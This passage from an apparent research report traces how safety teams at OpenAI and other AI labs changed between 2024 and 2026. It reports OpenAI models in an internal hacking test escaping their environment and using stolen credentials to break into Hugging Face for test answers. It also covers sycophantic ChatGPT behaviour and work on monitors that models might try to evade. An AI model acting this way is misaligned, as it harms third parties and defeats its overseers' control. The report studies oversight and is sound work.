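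The committee gained power after news coverage of Superalignment had died down in September, whereas the theory of decoupling would predict that it would become a formality. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would be independent of management and could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) reported the other main change, Altman's departure from the committee, which OpenAI later declined to explain.

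The committee got legal protection a year later, when OpenAI reorganised its profit-making business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI's non-profit parent kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan. Delaware's review began in October 2024, after reports that OpenAI wanted to free the business from the non-profit altogether. Both states agreed not to object in October 2025, on conditions that included these:

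- The committee belongs to the non-profit, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- It can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- OpenAI must tell California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

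The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the committee's power to halt releases among the commitments the state secured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) can end only with both sides' written consent. OpenAI can't discard the committee simply by reassigning staff, as it could with Superalignment's team of about 25 people.

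Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reported the testimony that September and called it encouraging, but noted that OpenAI had not given details of when or why the committee acted. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. Without staff, it would depend on the company's teams for most of what it knows about a model.

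Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, welcomed him as someone willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

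### The turn in policy

California's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. OpenAI opposed it. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been for AI companies to evaluate long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and let lawmakers use the results as a template. If he was right, evaluation teams existed partly to prepare for regulation, and a company that expected no regulation would have less use for one.

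Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, at the international AI summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

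The public was still interested in AI, but governments had become less willing to regulate catastrophic risks. That change is the most likely to matter to teams that study those risks.

| Date | Policy | OpenAI's safety teams and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; California Senate passes SB 1047 | Superalignment dissolved; Safety and Security Committee formed |
| July 2024 | US senators write to Altman about safety | Head of Preparedness reassigned |
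| September 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed | Committee given power to delay releases |
| October 2024 | Delaware begins its review of OpenAI's restructuring | AGI Readiness dissolved |
| January and February 2025 | Biden's order revoked; Paris summit | No major change reported |
| March and April 2025 | No comparable event | Second head of Preparedness leaves; safety framework revised |

Two of the four losses in the right-hand column came before the veto. OpenAI could have foreseen a change in Washington by the summer of 2024, when Trump was campaigning on a promise to repeal Biden's order. But if OpenAI had expected less regulation, it would have had little reason to strengthen its board committee in September.

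### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness was a small policy team that advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, announced his resignation in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI dissolved the team at the same time and divided its work among other departments.

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. This was bound to make headlines because his job was to judge readiness, but he left because he wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed, judge the industry with less bias, and work on questions that concerned all AI companies. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, also noted that he disagreed with Altman over China. Brundage favoured cooperation on safety and warned that treating AI as a contest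 would encourage both countries to cut corners.

Kokotajlo had independently described the limits on publishing two months earlier, when he told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks and of the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 had also begun with a paper. A policy team produces little besides papers and advice, so limits on publication hamper it more than they would hamper a team that builds filters.

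Another member, Rosie Campbell, testified about the closure at the 2026 trial. Managers told the team that OpenAI was going to dissolve it and that its members could look for other jobs inside the company. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account shows that a company can lose expertise when it integrates a team, even if it offers every member another job, because people who came for a particular kind of work may leave.

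The closure came less than a month after the SB 1047 veto, so its timing fits the fading of policy attention better than Superalignment's did. But the federal government was still active on AI, and Biden issued a national security memorandum on it the day after Brundage's announcement. OpenAI had also just created a Mission Alignment team, which lasted until early 2026. Creating that team would have been odd if OpenAI was closing others like it because politicians had stopped paying attention.

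Brundage's exit best explains when the team closed. OpenAI would have had trouble replacing him, since few people had his experience, but it apparently did not try. The company was also becoming a more conventional business. It had hired a new chief financial officer and a chief product officer that summer and raised $6.6 billion from investors at the start of October. Campbell said she had watched the company become less interested in research and more interested in products. But no executive is on record linking this commercial turn to the closure, so the evidence for a connection is weaker than it was for Microsoft's Ethics and Society team.

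### Preparedness without a head

The Preparedness team kept its name through 2024 and 2025, but its leadership kept changing. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work.

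Candela left the post in late March 2025, again without an announcement. Three weeks later he revealed the move on LinkedIn, joking that he had become an intern on a team applying AI to health care, after years away from writing code. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had helped prepare the next version of the safety framework. The company did not replace him. It said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews test results, was in charge of all governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group for a one-year term. OpenAI said that rotating the chair combined continuity with fresh perspectives, though it also meant that the person making the hardest judgements would not hold the job for long.

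OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April, shortly after Obsolete had asked for comment. The new version dropped persuasion from the catastrophic risks that OpenAI tracks, leaving it to the company's usage rules, but kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. It also allowed that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models with extra training for a dangerous task, such as bioengineering, and the new framework largely abandoned that promise. Without such tests, a company may underestimate what a determined person could get a model to do.

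A few days earlier the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that the description was not very fair. Automated tests save time, so a shorter period could in principle cover as much. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and it had released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing its safety report.

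In November 2025 OpenAI described in more detail how outside groups test its models, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It said independent groups had tested GPT-5 for deception, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods, and that some had examined versions without the usual safeguards. OpenAI paid most of these groups, and they needed its approval to publish. It did not say how many days they had for testing.

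Competition explains the changes of spring 2025 better than anything else. The clause about rivals is evidence of this, and Google had released its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report a few weeks earlier. The turn in policy probably made the changes easier. OpenAI had promised at Seoul to publish safety reports, but nobody could fine it for failing to do so, and SB 1047 would have made some of its commitments enforceable. Candela seems to have chosen to move, but OpenAI decided to leave his post empty afterwards.

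### Chatbots and mental health

Public attention turned next to ChatGPT's effects on its users. At the end of April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering, after users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was off about the model before its release. The testers had no authority over the release, and OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

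In August the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. More families sued in November, and a New York Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to the chatbot. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In October it estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With that many people at risk, even a rare failure could lead to many lawsuits, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse.

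Politicians responded faster to these cases than they had to warnings about catastrophe. The cases had identifiable victims with grieving parents, and SB 1047's supporters had none to point to. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were still reviewing the restructuring, told OpenAI on 5 September that they had "serious concerns" about children and teenagers, according to AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Republican senators wrote to AI companies' chief executives at the end of the month. On 13 October Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 243, which sets safety rules for companion chatbots. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the new law could allow users to bring class actions.

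OpenAI added parental controls, made crisis hotlines easier to reach, formed an eight-person council of outside experts on well-being and offered research grants. On 27 October it announced that it had retrained ChatGPT to respond better to users in distress. The attorneys general approved the restructuring within a day. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued that these measures, together with private negotiations, appear to have persuaded them. The agreement with California includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers, though it is much vaguer than the terms about the Safety and Security Committee. Public attention had influence here because the two attorneys general could act on it while OpenAI needed their approval.

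Public attention did not keep Andrea Vallone, the person most closely associated with the problem, at OpenAI. She led the model policy team, which worked out how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. News that she would leave broke in November, and she joined Anthropic in January 2026. OpenAI said it was looking for a replacement and had the team report to the head of safety systems in the meantime. The team continued without her, and Kolter listed it among OpenAI's safety groups at the 2026 trial. By contrast, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Google's Responsible Innovation team all ended when their leaders left. Vallone's team worked on a product in daily use, and OpenAI was in court over the behaviour the team was responsible for, so closing it would have been reckless even on purely commercial grounds.

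On 27 December Altman publicly advertised for a new head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus shares, and warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job". Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, discussed the search alongside the lawsuits, and Altman himself mentioned mental health in his post. But the duties he described were mostly about cybersecurity, biology and systems that can improve themselves, and OpenAI had warned earlier that month that its next models might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The company needed someone for that work regardless of the press coverage. Public attention probably affected how prominently OpenAI advertised the job more than its decision to fill it. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Next Web, after the post had been empty for more than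 ten months.

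## 2026: rogue agents, reorganised teams and outside assessors

### Mission Alignment

In early 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, about sixteen months after creating it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the seven employees had moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become the company's "chief futurist".

Accounts differ about what the team was for. Platformer wrote that it promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Other outlets used text about alignment research to describe the team, and in July The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it Superalignment's successor. "Alignment" in the team's name seems to have meant keeping the company true to its mission, though the word also suggests alignment research.

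Platformer broke the story and is more likely to be right. A team of seven could hardly have replaced Superalignment, whose remaining researchers had moved to other parts of the research division in 2024. If the team's job was to promote the mission, it barely counts as a safety team, and its closure is weak evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety research.

Sam Altman had announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, the day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two leading researchers announced they were leaving. A team that reminded everyone of the company's purpose would have been useful that day, though this is a guess from the timing. The closure is hard to connect with public attention. At about the same time, OpenAI was hiring Dylan Scandinaro to lead Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, so it was not abandoning all its safety posts.

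### A reorganisation that began before the scandal

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had put its safety and research teams under one leader, and other outlets repeated the news the next day. Mia Glaese became vice-president of research and safety, a new post. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

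Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". He said safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

Several other people with safety or ethics jobs left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the staff group that reviews OpenAI's test results, left in July. By mid-August Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists these departures with those of the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. An anonymous source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. That doesn't explain all of them, since Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, stepped down because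 of her health. But OpenAI was clearly changing leaders throughout the company, including in safety.

The public learned about the year's main scandal after the merger.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 July | Merged safety and research | Heidecke is leaving |
| Week of 20 July | Disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's models had hacked another company |
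| End of July | Divided Preparedness's work by subject | Nothing yet |
| Early August | Slowed its next model | The model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability |
| 17 and 18 August | Denied that it had disbanded Preparedness | The Financial Times had reported that it had |
| 26 August | Published its account of the break-in | More details of the incident |

Press coverage of the break-in therefore can't have caused the merger. The break-in itself happened earlier in July, so executives may already have known about it, and private alarm could have contributed. Chen's memo and the coming share sale are better explanations.

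### The break-in and OpenAI's own red line

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, described what OpenAI disclosed about a test of how well two of its models could hack. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was more capable and still unreleased. OpenAI had removed or reduced their usual safety limits for the test and put them in an environment with no direct internet connection. The models found an unknown security flaw and worked their way across OpenAI's corporate network to the internet. They used stolen login details to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, and which had the answers to the test.

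The models were acting as agents, carrying out a long task on their own with software tools. They cheated much as the robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does when it covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, pointed out that they kept to the goal OpenAI had set. Early reports described them working alone for days, but by mid-August The Next Web was describing a breakout that went undetected for months. Reports of similar behaviour by Anthropic's and Meta's models soon followed.

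In its safety framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the two models involved in the incident had reached that level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" of the framework supported that conclusion. He also saw room for dispute, because one version of the test requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the break-in may not have involved the most severe kind.

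This was the second such dispute that year. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this one could not. Johnson argued in July that this excuse no longer applied.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, the board body that can delay releases. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because it had found that the model's hacking ability had reached the critical threshold. It also moved computing power to alignment and monitoring. In 2023 and 2024, when there was no comparable scandal, executives had routinely refused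 Superalignment's requests for extra chips.

The press probably made these decisions more urgent, but a company that finds its models inside another firm's servers has good reasons to act even without press coverage. The framework also mattered because it gave critics a published standard to quote. OpenAI applied that standard days after dividing up the team responsible for measuring such risks. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so it is unclear whether anyone from Preparedness was involved.

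The slowdown was evidently meant to be temporary. OpenAI's *Security* page lists *Path to Astra*, a post dated 1 September about critical capabilities and safeguards. Astra is OpenAI's leading line of models, so within a month the company was explaining how it would go ahead.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

On 17 August, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed the Financial Times's report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied it the next day.

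The two sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle the work, divided by subject. These leaders report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". In July, the title had included the word "interim". Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now studies what would follow if AI systems began to improve themselves, a narrower job than the one he had held for about five months.

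Accounts differ on whether OpenAI "disbanded" its team for preparing for catastrophic AI risks, and on its motives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products, much as he had written when he resigned in 2024. An unnamed source described growing anxiety among staff that the company was not paying enough attention.

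The Financial Times's description of the structure seems more accurate. OpenAI responded by listing subjects with separate leaders, but did not name anyone who had taken over the whole team. The objection is fair, though, if "disbanded" implies that the work stopped.

The change was also smaller than it seemed from the headlines, because several teams had shared the work since spring 2025 and Preparedness had had no head for about two-thirds of that time.

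OpenAI made this change within about ten days of disclosing the break-in. If it closed safety teams when attention faded, it would have waited. The change doesn't fit decoupling either, because OpenAI gave up the team's name when doing so would hurt its reputation, and kept at least some of the work. Most likely, the split was part of the reorganisation already under way in early July, and the scandal was not enough to stop it.

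### Promises of outside access

The break-in led politicians and researchers to demand information more than new departments. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about rogue agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Nolan in the first week that outsiders should be able to see what happens inside AI laboratories before something goes wrong.

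Outsiders already had some access. In early 2026 several companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a result, and the companies approved which private details it could include. But outsiders still ran many of their tests on finished models shortly before release.

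Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo is another evaluator, and specialises in models that secretly work against their developers. It gave three reasons:

- A company uses its models internally long before it releases them, and a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
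- The danger depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.
- Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, an evaluator with staff-like access inside a company. Still, the first argument plainly applies to the break-in, which happened during an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

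OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as part of a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

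*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had named four areas for outside assessors to test and set out seven principles, one of which would give it time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that attackers can't exploit an unrepaired flaw, but it also gives a company time to prepare its response. Eight days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promises might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

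Public attention is hard to separate from competition here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Without the break-in, though, Anthropic's pledge would have put less pressure on OpenAI to match it.

### Three dismissals

At the start of October, less than three weeks after Altman's promise, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

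The three researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Chan (2026) reported both sides on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

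Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The three feared that the company's statements about them had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

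Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule because he thinks safety requires it, and an employer can enforce the rule more strictly against someone whose work is inconvenient. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith through channels the company has set out. That promise would not clearly cover someone who gave an outside evaluator more than his managers had approved. As with Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in 2021, outsiders can't see the files, so they can't tell whether the material was dangerous to share or merely embarrassing.

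OpenAI dismissed these researchers when its safety work was under closer public scrutiny than ever, so the attention evidently did not protect them. It may even have exposed them to a new risk, because safety staff had more reason to talk to outsiders, and more chances to break a rule by doing so, after the break-in brought METR into the company.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started work with access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had desks and company equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

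Anthropic gave its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could study the private evidence and report their conclusions to the public. Anthropic said that they needed expertise and had to be independent, which meant not owning shares in the company they were judging. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, on more limited terms, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

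The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used that right to print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

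Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument, and METR was unsure how to interpret some of the evidence it saw. This is still better than relying on Anthropic's judgement alone. The problem will probably recur, because as assessors see more, companies will want to keep more of the evidence from competitors.

Despite those gaps, the report drew attention to the risk it described and added to worries that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. Some people in the field called for new regulation. An internal team might have reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic could have decided whether anyone outside the company heard about it.

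### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
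| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward; later, the company's monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
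| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Critics said these terms were much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

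Von Arx thought these conversations were important because employees "tell you what you're missing". An assessor that gets only the documents it asks for may never learn that it should have asked for others.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an assessor can see a lot about one training run and nothing about the rest of the company.

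Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stated that Transluce's access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the raw reasoning these models write before they answer. They can also study records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

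Apollo Research has a larger team and more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work for four months, and Apollo plans to publish two reports. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the findings.

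Rules like these would have been useful in September, because they set out in advance who may talk to an outside evaluator and what the evaluator may do with the information. Korbak's dismissal seems to have been about those questions. The rules also make it harder for an employee to warn an evaluator about something OpenAI would prefer not to discuss.

Goodfire is the least like an outside assessor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

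Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots overall, partly because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The accord required less than the pledge, so OpenAI could say it had kept its word to the government without meeting Altman's public commitment.

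None of the four assessors can stop a release. The Safety and Security Committee can, and Transluce will give it complete, unredacted findings and can bring it disputes over access. This might partly make up for the committee's apparent lack of staff, but it is unclear whether its members will act on the findings.

### Why outsiders and not new teams

Earlier waves of public attention had helped create named teams, such as Facebook's bias team in 2018 and OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have founded a comparable safety team in the months after the break-in. Apart from slowing a model and admitting outside assessors, it responded mainly by monitoring its own systems more closely.

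In its November announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted at length, OpenAI said that it had recently worked with METR, an outside assessor, on a stress test of its monitoring and had preliminarily agreed to another. METR will also review the monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described in general terms how the company isolates models during research, watches them in use and discloses incidents.

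Much of the difference is probably due to the nature of the scandal. In 2018 a company could answer complaints about biased software by hiring people to look for bias. In 2026 people doubted that AI companies could supervise their own models or would admit it when they failed. Another team reporting to the same executives would not have settled those doubts, while outside assessors could at least report failures without risking a job at the company.

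Outside groups were also better prepared than in earlier years. By 14 August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and much of that period came before the break-in was public. It had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. Public attention seems to have expanded and sped up work that was already under way, much as it had done in 2023 for OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk.

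Comparing named teams with outside assessors may still understate what happened inside the companies. Somebody at OpenAI has to build and run the monitoring, and the company could have added many people to existing teams without announcing it. The assessors also depend on this internal work. Transluce is judging OpenAI's alignment tests, so it can't replace the people who design them. If OpenAI let those teams shrink, the assessors would have less to examine and fewer knowledgeable employees to question.

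The pilots would also be easy to end, because OpenAI could choose not to renew them. Transluce's six-week pilot ends in January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early that year, but they have not yet settled the terms. OpenAI had to reassign people to close Superalignment and to divide Preparedness, and both changes made the news.

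## Teams that lasted at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic

Some safety teams that began before the cuts of 2022 and 2023 still exist, including an alignment team at Google DeepMind, the office that writes Microsoft's AI rules, and several research groups at Anthropic. All three companies were racing to release AI products while ethics teams were closing elsewhere, so product pressure doesn't always end a safety team. But a team may also survive because it never interferes with other teams' work. Its survival shows that the company kept paying for safety work, not that the work changed a product or delayed a release.

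### Google DeepMind's alignment team

DeepMind has employed technical safety researchers since about 2016. Two of the first were Jan Leike, who later co-led Superalignment at OpenAI, and Victoria Krakovna, who was still on the team in 2024. At first the team worked mainly with very simple AI systems. In 2017, for example, it published a set of small grid-shaped games that test whether a learning program damages its surroundings or exploits a badly designed reward. No Google product depended on this research, so it would have been easy to cut once the alarm of 2014 and 2015 had faded. But the team had the support of Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had worried about AI since before Google bought the company. He was still its executive sponsor in 2024.

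The team's hardest test before 2026 was probably the merger of April 2023, when Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain to compete with OpenAI. Google DeepMind describes the result as "a single, focused team", in which a small group doing long-term research could easily have looked like a distraction. The group grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). It nearly doubled in less than two years, while Google was laying off thousands of people and splitting up Responsible Innovation. It was still small, with between 30 and 50 members in 2024, depending on whom one counts, which implies that it started 2023 with between 16 and 26.

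By 2024 two older groups at Google DeepMind, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, had become a single AGI Safety and Alignment team. Half of the team did research on oversight and interpretability. The other half, Frontier Safety, wrote Google's safety framework and tested models for dangerous abilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team. Dragan also ran the larger organisation it belonged to, which included the people who trained the current Gemini models to behave safely.

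The team has since moved much closer to Google's products. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that it used to avoid problems that were already priorities for Gemini, because these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. They gave three reasons for the change. Today's models may be similar enough to later ones that solutions will carry over. Choices made now may affect how later models turn out. And if progress is very fast, the next few Gemini models could be doing AI research, so those particular models need to be aligned.

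The team's work on monitoring is an example of this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar recall that around 2024, most people they heard from thought this text reflected the model's reasoning too unreliably to be useful for safety. Their team argued that the problem mostly affects easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. On hard tasks, the team reasoned, a model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, so a harmful plan should leave traces there. In tests, the team found that models struggled to hide such plans from a monitor. It then helped Google's security staff build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally.

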